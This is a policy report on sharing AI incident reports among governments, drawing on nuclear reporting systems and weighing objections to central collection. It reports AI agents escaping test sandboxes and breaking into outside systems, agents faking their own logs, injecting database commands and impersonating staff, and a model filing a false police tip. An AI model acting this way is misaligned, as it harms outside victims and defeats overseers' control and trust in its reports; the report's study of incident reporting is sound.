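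Nuclear companies have their own network, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989. WANO's *Industry Working Groups* describes meetings where members share experience and help one another with daily problems. More than 750 people attended in 2024. The NEA and IAEA point out that operators can typically draw on several such sources, while regulators have fewer. The Frontier Model Forum is a rough equivalent of WANO for AI developers, but governments have no AI equivalent of the nuclear regulators' system.

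A serious accident could involve all four. The government would alert its neighbours under the convention, then give the public an INES rating. The operator would discuss the failure with other companies through WANO, and the national coordinator would file a detailed report once investigators understood the cause. The rusty pipe in Slovakia would need no international alarm, but a report about it might help another plant avoid an accident.

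### Uneven reporting and repeated events

The number of reports has fallen since the system's early years. Countries sent 231 in 1985, 63 in 2002 and 77 in 2018. They sent 65 in 2024, about one for every six of the 415 power reactors then operating worldwide.

Fewer reports could mean that plants are safer, that coordinators choose events more strictly, or that they have less time to write reports. The NEA and IAEA warn against using the number of reports to measure safety. A country that sends many reports may simply be more candid.

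Staffing seems to be part of the problem. In their review of 2005–2008, the agencies called on national organisations to provide enough resources for timely reporting (IAEA). They repeated the appeal in almost the same words in the 2015–2017 review. The agencies evidently still saw a problem, though the sentence may have become a standard part of the foreword. Only 23 countries sent representatives to the 2025 meetings.

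Participation is also uneven under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members review one another's safety reports. The convention's *Summary Report* (2026) records that 13 of the 98 members submitted no report for the latest review and 11 submitted theirs late. Only one of those 24, China, had nuclear power plants in operation, so these figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem.

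Similar events can recur even after countries share the lessons from earlier ones. In 2015–2017 plants reported events similar to those in earlier years, and the NEA and IAEA concluded that corrective actions had not always been effective. *Recurring Events*, one of the NEA's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers*, is devoted to this problem. A regulator can read about a faulty procedure abroad and still not check whether its own plants use it. An AI clearinghouse could ask each recipient of a warning to record what it checked and changed, though this would add paperwork.

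### Whether the model would suit AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with authority to inspect and audit AI systems. The following month UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Neither suggestion was about the reporting system, which does not involve inspections. Wei and Heim examined nuclear incident reporting as a possible model for AI, but their study covers domestic US systems.

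Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few operators, and their reports may contain details that would be dangerous to publish. A small group of vetted experts could read those details and work out whether other developers have the same weakness. If an AI clearinghouse received 80 reports a year, as the nuclear system does, a few specialists could read them all carefully.

The nuclear deadlines might have been just short enough to help in the case of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's staff saw the escape in late May, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 July. If OpenAI had sent a short report within a month, and the report had taken three working days to be forwarded, foreign regulators would have had a warning by about the start of July. This assumes that OpenAI recognised the escape as a near miss, and that the United States had a regulator to tell and a coordinator who passed the report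 on.

Google and Anthropic, whose models also broke into other organisations' systems, needed the warning more than foreign regulators did. Both are American companies, so a US agency could have warned them without an international system. Some 30 countries have nuclear plants, and most of them have experience to contribute. Leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so many members of an AI exchange would mainly receive reports. They could still contribute evidence from victims, as Australia could have done after an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal.

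A nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is, licenses it and can send inspectors, who may notice an event that the operator has not reported. AI developers, by contrast, generally need no licence to train a model and can run tests in rented data centres. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Some countries with AI developers don't have a regulator like those that oversee nuclear plants. The EU has its AI Office, but Britain's AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, and US developers report to state agencies under different laws. The state agencies could exchange reports with foreign governments only as far as their laws allow.

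Commercial rivalry is probably the greatest obstacle to letting developers read one another's reports. A Slovak power plant loses no customers by telling a Japanese plant about a corroded pipe. But if OpenAI explains how its agents got around a safeguard, it may show a competitor how it trains them. Developers share an interest in preventing a disaster that could turn the public against all of them, but that interest is easier to ignore when the incident is small.

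The nuclear model also leaves out security events, which is where AI most needs help. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, a guide to learning from safety events, excludes them mainly because they are confidential. AI incidents are harder to divide into safety and security events. The Hugging Face breach began as a failure to control a model and became a cyberattack, so a system that accepted only safety reports might have received only part of the account.

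Before governments could run a similar exchange for AI, they would need to put several things in place:

- a body in each participating country that can require developers to report near misses, including those in internal tests;
- a shared definition of the events worth sending abroad;
- a national coordinator with enough technical knowledge to choose them and enough staff to send them on time;
- laws that let other governments receive a report without having to publish it;
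- an agreement on which details, if any, rival developers may see;
- a secure channel for incidents that are also cyberattacks.

The choice of host would also matter. The OECD has suspended Russia's participation in the NEA's group on operating experience, according to the group's mandate. The IAEA, which has a much wider membership, also hosts the reporting system. An AI exchange run only by the OECD would start without China, which is not a member and whose companies make the best open-weight models.

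## Proposals to pool AI incident reports among governments

AI has no equivalent of VigiBase or of the nuclear regulators' reporting system. Politicians and researchers have proposed international sharing of AI incidents, but they use the phrase for four different arrangements:

- a common format, which lets analysts compare reports from different countries;
- urgent alerts, which warn other governments while they can still act;
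- an exchange of case files, in which regulators send one another detailed accounts of what went wrong;
- a standing body with its own database, which searches reports from many countries for patterns.

A government can adopt any of these proposals without the others. A common reporting format is the easiest to agree on, since adopting one doesn't commit a government to sending its reports abroad.

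### A common format

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Sidhu and colleagues say it is intended as a global benchmark, though each country may adapt it to its own policies. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend building on the framework. They suggest a few common fields: a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm.

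These fields would let an analyst count similar incidents but would not always show whether two reports concern the same event. A victim rarely knows which model attacked it. To match its report with one from another country, analysts would also need traces of the attack, such as internet addresses and file names.

### Urgent alerts and the Paris Call

The most concrete commitment to alerts is in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists incident reporting among the areas where the signers want immediate results. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems essential. It supports timely sharing of information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other "material precursor signals of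 serious harm" among governments, among companies, and between the two.

The escape that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 could count as a precursor signal. But the signers only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline and doesn't name anyone to receive an alert. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth, which is fair at least on incident reporting.

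The list of signers grew quickly. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) names six countries, ten companies and four non-profits. The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

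OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face signed, so the developer and the victim in the July breach have accepted the same principles. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta were absent. Google's absence matters because its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

An alert system also has to accept incomplete reports. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

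### The UN Secretary-General's call

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He said more transparency about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

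Guterres mentioned near misses, while the EU's reporting duty covers only actual harm. The elements he listed for the framework include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight, but no alert system or shared database. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate the details.

### Exchanging case files

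Regulators within the EU can already exchange confidential reports. Beyond Europe, the network of national AI safety institutes is the obvious group to study case files, because its technical staff could try to reproduce a failure. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. The institutes coordinate research and develop tools for evaluating models.

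The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call gives it a role in making evaluations comparable, but not in handling incidents. Its members would also have few incident reports to share, because the British and American institutes cannot demand them, and reports made under California and New York law go to state offices outside the network. The institutes could still analyse cases that regulators or developers chose to send them.

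Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose contact points for specialists in each country, agreed rules on when to escalate a case, and joint exercises. They cite an exercise that the WHO ran in April 2026 to test how countries would exchange information and move staff during an epidemic. A similar exercise for AI could show, before a real incident, whether a regulator knows whom to call abroad.

### A standing international body

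Proposals for an international AI agency tend to focus on inspections or common standards and leave incident reports for later. A short, undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, is an exception. It proposes starting with the United States and China and eventually handing coordination to an international institute for AI security.

Discussion has at least moved on to preparing for serious incidents. More than 140 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended a conference in London in December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The conference built partly on an OECD expert workshop on AI incidents.

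Choosing a host for the pooled reports would be difficult. The OECD doesn't include China. In July 2026 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, but the United States would be unlikely to send it reports about American models. The UN includes both countries, but negotiating who may read which reports would probably take years. A small foundation like the one that runs VigiBase might be easier for both countries to accept.

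### A channel between the United States and China

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the US and China would create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that neither side agreed to slow development.

The best argument for such a channel, given in the memo, is that one government could mistake an AI failure in the other country for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers. Through the channel, the US government could promptly explain what had happened and confirm that the developer had stopped the agent.

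Under the memo's plan, each government would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The report would describe the model, the failure, its impact, and whether the developer had contained it. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

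These triggers would miss most early warnings. The May escape met none of them, and the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify only if the company's losses exceeded $200,000. The memo also proposes that developers from both countries review the reports, which would show each company its rivals' failures. Technical staff from the two governments would be safer reviewers.

In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) also wants direct channels for companies and researchers. Engineers could explain a technical problem to one another faster than diplomats could, but without permission from both governments, the companies' lawyers might forbid the conversation.

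### What Chinese rules already require

China required incident reports before any US state did. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

The Future of Life Institute describes two sets of Chinese rules specific to generative AI. Under measures from August 2023, a provider that detects illegal content or misuse of its model must promptly stop generating the content, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Rules from January 2023 require providers of deepfake services to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Separate cybersecurity rules also apply.

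These duties concern what a model produces and how people use it. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to an agent that escaped during an internal test. Chinese law also treats some political speech as illegal content, and other governments would have little use for reports about that.

### How many governments are ready

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The indicators cover institutions, testing, verification, emergency response, accountability and international cooperation. They placed each country in a tier for each indicator and counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

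| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |

Twice as many countries take part in international mechanisms as have reliable ways to exchange information about incidents. An exchange needs a working arrangement on each side, and both countries have stable arrangements for cross-border sharing in only 21 (8%) of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 countries.

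The study relied on public information, so it may underestimate confidential channels. It included only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries, so it provides little evidence about the countries that might depend most on warnings from abroad. It does not rank countries. Its contributors included people from Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

### Obstacles to sharing

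Secrecy laws are an obstacle to pooling reports, but legislators can amend them. California's law lets officials send reports only to listed bodies, which do not include foreign governments. The state could send a report to the federal government, which might pass it on to other countries. The EU's AI Act already allows exchanges with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A developer could avoid some of these limits by sending its own report to several governments, or by agreeing in advance that the receiving body may forward it.

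Distrust between rivals is harder to remove. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American companies published detailed information about new risks, while none of the Chinese companies did. American officials might conclude that they would give more than they received, although the comparison covers only what companies publish. Chinese companies may tell their government much more, and a confidential channel would draw on those reports.

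Governments could also abuse the channel, for example by claiming after a deliberate cyberattack that an AI agent had acted alone. The state that was attacked would want evidence, such as the agent's logs or the address of the server it ran on, which the other state might refuse to provide. The channel could therefore reduce misunderstandings over small incidents but would be least reliable in a serious dispute. Rival states do share nuclear safety reports, but those seldom raise the question of who attacked whom.

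Military uses of AI also make it harder for governments to share incident reports. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring. Governments could exclude weapons and intelligence systems from an exchange, as the World Internet Conference study excluded military AI from its assessment. Even then, if a bank and an army used the same general-purpose model, a report about the bank's copy could expose a weakness in the army's. Governments would probably withhold the method of attack and share only a precaution.

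Governments could pool incident reports even if their definitions of an incident differ. Sidhu and colleagues point out that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine who has to report, but a database can use several classification systems at once. A shared record could therefore state which country's definition an event met, whether anyone was harmed and whether the developer's controls held. The United States could submit an escape as a control incident even if the EU would not have required a report. National totals would not be comparable, because countries would be counting different things.

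The concentration of AI developers in the United States and China may be the most serious obstacle to pooling reports. If both countries stayed out, a pool would contain many accounts from victims but few explanations of the incidents. Other countries could use access to their markets as leverage. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a country. Such a requirement could persuade a company that wants European customers, but a small country acting alone would have far less influence.

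### What countries without frontier developers can contribute

Barbados has no frontier AI developer, but AI agents can attack its banks. At the November summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. To do either, the government would first need to know whose agent was responsible. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, so Barbados could not count on a US prosecution to establish this.

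Such a country would mainly receive warnings, signs to look for in its logs, and advice on which services to disconnect. In return, it could send evidence the developer lacks about when an intrusion began, what the agent changed, and how much the damage cost.

A country could also report AI failures that occur in its own languages. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel on AI found in a brief that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer that tests mostly in English might never see those failures.

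### One agent, four countries

Suppose a developer in California tests an agent in February 2027, and the agent gets onto the internet. Over a weekend it uses stolen passwords to break into computers at a bank in Barbados, a hospital in France and a shipping company in China. The hospital's appointment system stops working for two hours, but nobody is hurt. The developer discovers the escape ten days later.

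During those ten days, each victim knows only about its own break-in and may blame ordinary criminals. After that, the arrangement determines who learns that the break-ins are connected.

| Arrangement | Who would learn that one agent was responsible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The US government, if the developer follows the White House's demand; the EU's AI Office, if the AI Act covers the test; any victim the developer contacts | Barbados depends on the developer's goodwill |
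| Common format | Nobody new | Someone still has to send the reports |
| Paris Call alerts | France and other signers, if a signer sends an alert | No agreed system or deadline |
| US–China channel | China, if Washington uses the channel | France and Barbados are outside it |
| UN framework | Possibly all UN members | Governments would have to agree on a duty to share |
| Exchange of case files | Regulators in participating countries | The full account may take months |
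| Standing body with a database | All member governments, possibly before the developer | The victims' governments must send reports quickly |

Neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act would clearly require a report here. The developer could still write to all three victims on the day it found the escape, as the US federal guidance recommends.

Only the standing body could connect the reports without the developer's help. If all three governments sent reports within four days, its analysts might notice that the same internet address appeared in each. They could ask the American contact point to find out who was using the server, and the developer might then stop the agent six days earlier.

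This would fail if the agent had used a different hijacked computer for each attack, or if the bank had kept no logs. A list of national contact points would be cheaper than a new organisation and would let Barbados ask the US government about the suspicious address. But Barbados would be asking about a single break-in, without knowing that France and China had the same question.

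## Objections to central government collection

A clearinghouse gives one government many candid accounts of failure. Critics fear that companies will stop writing such accounts, thieves will steal them or officials will misuse them. Others think the clearinghouse would leave the public uninformed, duplicate existing duties or cover the wrong companies. An objection that doesn't apply to every reasonable design is a reason to change the design, not to reject the idea.

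### Reports as evidence against the company

Hoefer, who favours incident reports, notes that a candid one may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts help other developers prevent a repeat, but they could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor just as much. Claude submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October. Those dates are useful to anyone designing a monitoring system, but they would also be useful in a complaint against Anthropic, and the police did criticise the delay.

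Companies' lawyers have recent reasons to be cautious. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

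The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that told developers to disclose incidents immediately. A lawyer could reasonably assume that whatever a company tells the task force may reach the FTC. But the FTC had opened its investigation in the summer, before Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October, so the subpoenas aren't evidence that it punished Anthropic for disclosing (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

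OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. Neither company threatened to investigate incidents less, but a company that planned to would be unlikely to announce it.

Cybersecurity provides better evidence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. US companies often hire breach investigators through a law firm, because legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court. In 2020, outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations by CrowdStrike, a large security firm. To preserve privilege, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend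 security improvements, and refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police. Increasingly, they ask investigators not to write a final report.

The interviews describe what lawyers do but don't measure how much security suffers as a result. AI developers may be even more guarded than the companies in the study. Those companies were victims of attacks, whereas OpenAI's own agents carried one out.

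Yet these habits developed without any AI clearinghouse. A plaintiff or regulator can demand a company's internal documents whether or not it has filed a report, so most of the fear would remain without a clearinghouse. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the material that companies produce while responding to an incident, even if no lawyer took part, and in return requiring the companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis.

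An AI law could do the same. Software records an agent's actions before any lawyer hears of the incident, so the law could require developers to keep those records and to report the cause and the fix. It could also protect engineers' drafts and discussions and add a safe harbor for near misses. The required facts might still hurt the company in court, but the company could no longer avoid disclosing them by not writing a final report.

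### A target for thieves

Someone who breaks into a clearinghouse, rather than into one developer's systems, may learn how every developer's safeguards failed, including weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

An intruder has already gotten into a comparable system at CISA, one of the three agencies behind the federal guidance on AI incidents. The agency's Chemical Security Assessment Tool held companies' accounts of the dangerous chemicals they stored, the weak points of their plants and their security plans. It also held personal details, sometimes including passport numbers, of people the government had checked for terrorist ties. Companies submitted this material between June 2007 and July 2023.

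In January 2024 an intruder planted a hidden program on a network device connected to the tool and used it several times over two days. CISA (2024) told the companies that it took the system offline on 26 January, the day it noticed the intrusion. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had got past the device or taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not include the keys.

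Encryption seems to have prevented a disaster, but CISA handled the aftermath less well. Its letter to the companies is dated 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion and about three months after the press had reported it (The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). By comparison, California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. CISA also had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so it had to ask the companies to warn them.

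The risk of theft is a good argument for limiting what a clearinghouse stores, but a weak argument against building one. A clearinghouse doesn't need model weights, and it could delete working attack code once the affected companies have fixed the flaw. It could also encrypt the restricted annexes separately from the summaries and accept a legal deadline for telling those who submitted reports about a breach. Without a clearinghouse, the information would still be at risk, because developers would hold the originals and their systems can be compromised too. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over one of the company's internal servers.

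### Political, commercial and military misuse

A government could use a company's reported failures to punish it for its politics, help a competitor or gain a military advantage. Anthropic described a similar danger, though not in connection with a clearinghouse, when it filed to go public in October 2026. It warned investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", possibly including selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

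Anthropic has reason to worry. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed it to remove safety guardrails from Claude and, when the dispute escalated, labelled the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" for protected speech, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). In October Anthropic was still asking for a full-court rehearing in a case over the label.

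Emil Michael, who is now building the federal reporting system, was on the Pentagon's side of that dispute. Court-released emails show Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing over the guardrails (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*). Michael has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

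His system is also meant to collect jailbreaks. A department that wanted a company to remove its guardrails would then hold a list of ways around them. Nothing public suggests that anyone plans to use the list this way, but a developer could reasonably want a law that forbids it.

A single report can also lead to a product being withdrawn. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reported that the export controls of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak to the government. Amazon probably did not want this outcome, since it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, but a competitor with no such stake could send the same kind of report.

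None of these actions required a clearinghouse. One private tip was enough to prompt the export controls, and no statute limited what officials could do with it. A law that created a clearinghouse could list the permitted uses of reports, forbid officials from considering them when they award contracts, and require a record of every official who opens one. It should still give export officials some access, because they need to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

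Courts can enforce such limits, but slowly. The judge ruled on the supply chain label about seven months after the dispute began, and a company could lose a lot of business in that time. The danger of misuse is a strong reason to keep the reports out of the Pentagon and the White House, and where courts can't restrain the government, it is a sufficient reason not to collect them centrally.

### Private filing instead of public disclosure

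A company that has filed a confidential report can tell journalists that it has informed the authorities and decline to say more. The public could then learn less than if the company had felt obliged to explain itself. The FDA's hidden device reports show how much information a confidential channel can keep from the public.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that publicity already works better than regulation. In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice.

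Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, although no regulator had required them to. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish.

As Neely acknowledges, two reports are weak evidence, and both organisations had reputations to protect. The pressure also depends on an outsider knowing what happened. Epoch could publish its own account, but nobody outside OpenAI could have published one of the escape its staff saw in May.

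Nobody seems to have measured whether confidential reporting reduces public disclosure of AI incidents, and the state systems are too new to provide evidence. Legislators could guard against a drop in disclosure by requiring a public summary whenever an incident harms someone outside the company. California's public records exemption restricts what officials release but does not stop a developer from publishing its own account.

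### Duplicate duties

From January 2027, a frontier developer will be subject to three similar state laws. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's RAISE Act and has the same deadline. Fischer and Presta find that all three laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. If an agent injured someone, the developer might have to send the same facts to all three states, and perhaps also to the EU's AI Office and the White House. Collectively, the authorities would learn almost nothing new from the later reports.

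One frontier developer proposed a remedy in a June 2026 blueprint, described by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), that would write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. This would reduce the number of filings, but if Congress copied the states' definition, the federal law would have the same gap. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

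AI developers do not appear to have published estimates of what overlapping reporting requirements cost them. The cost is probably modest for large companies, because they must investigate serious incidents anyway and California's form is short. More of the work may be deciding which definitions an event meets and when each deadline starts. A clearinghouse could reduce that work by accepting one form and forwarding it to every authority entitled to a copy. Duplication is therefore an argument for central collection if the clearinghouse replaces the separate filings rather than adding another.

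### Open models and small deployers

Matias and Zhang's criticism of computing thresholds would apply to any register built around a few large firms. They point out that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many agents served finance and business operations. Meta's agent system, Muse, passed four million users soon after its release in September.

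A central government register would miss incidents involving open-weight models run on private computers, and its totals could make the firms that report look like the main source of incidents.

Matias and Zhang want to widen reporting. A clearinghouse could require companies that deploy agents to report severe incidents, and accept voluntary reports from victims and from the platforms that host open models. It would still miss a criminal's agent if its victims never noticed it.

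Wider coverage would also add to the workload. If one in a thousand of Muse's four million users had a reportable problem each year, the clearinghouse would receive 4,000 reports about that product alone. At two days per report, checking them would take about 36 analysts. Software could sort the minor cases so that analysts read only the severe or unusual ones.

Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs. This problem would affect a company's internal investigation or a private database as much as a government record.

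### What critics would use instead

Independent databases are open to the public and harder for a president to control. But Croxton and colleagues point out that the OECD's database and the one run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, depend on continued support from those organisations. A federal hub would have a legal guarantee, though legislators could still underfund it. An independent database also cannot require a developer to hand over its logs.

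An industry exchange lets engineers discuss a flaw without prosecutors present. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers exploitable flaws that could compromise safety or security, so a flaw in a sandbox might qualify. OpenAI was a party to the agreement, yet other developers found similar incidents of their own only after the Hugging Face breach became public. An exchange among companies also wouldn't narrow the gap between what companies and governments know about AI's risks. The Institute for Law & AI gives narrowing that gap as one reason for mandatory reports.

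Insurers have a financial reason to learn which precautions work. Neely notes that Lloyd's Register, which insurers funded, effectively regulated shipping for most of the nineteenth century, and that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. US workplace safety law later adopted much of this private system. An AI insurer could similarly require its customers to keep logs and report escapes.

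The cybersecurity study gives reasons to doubt insurers as an alternative to a clearinghouse. Insurers there encouraged companies to involve lawyers early to limit the cost of lawsuits, and the lawyers now withhold documents from the insurers. An escape that harms nobody also produces no claim, so an insurer might never hear of it unless the policy required notice. Hoefer expects incident records to show insurers which controls reduce risk, so insurers would also have a use for a clearinghouse.

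In a federated system like the one Dixon and Frase describe, each agency could keep its own reports. The central authority would hold only an index listing the date, the model, the type of failure and the agency that has the full report. A thief or hostile official who got into the index would learn much less than from a complete archive. But each agency would have to protect its own reports, which could be hard for a new office like New York's. Analysts would also need longer to compare cases.

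### Which objections are decisive

Government misuse is the only objection that could rule out a clearinghouse altogether, because officials who ignore the law would also ignore legal limits on incident reports. Where courts can enforce those limits, the other objections affect what the clearinghouse should collect, how long it should keep the data and who should run it.

No design can satisfy every critic, because some of the remedies conflict. Stronger confidentiality makes companies more willing to record incidents in writing, but the public learns less. Including small deployers fills a gap in the record, but it adds paperwork and creates a larger collection of reports to protect.

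For severe incidents, a central index that leaves the full files with individual agencies is a reasonable compromise, as long as each agency can protect its files. Reports of near misses need more protection, since companies can usually hide near misses. If legislators won't restrict how officials use those reports, it would be safer to send them to a body outside the government, like the foundation that runs VigiBase.
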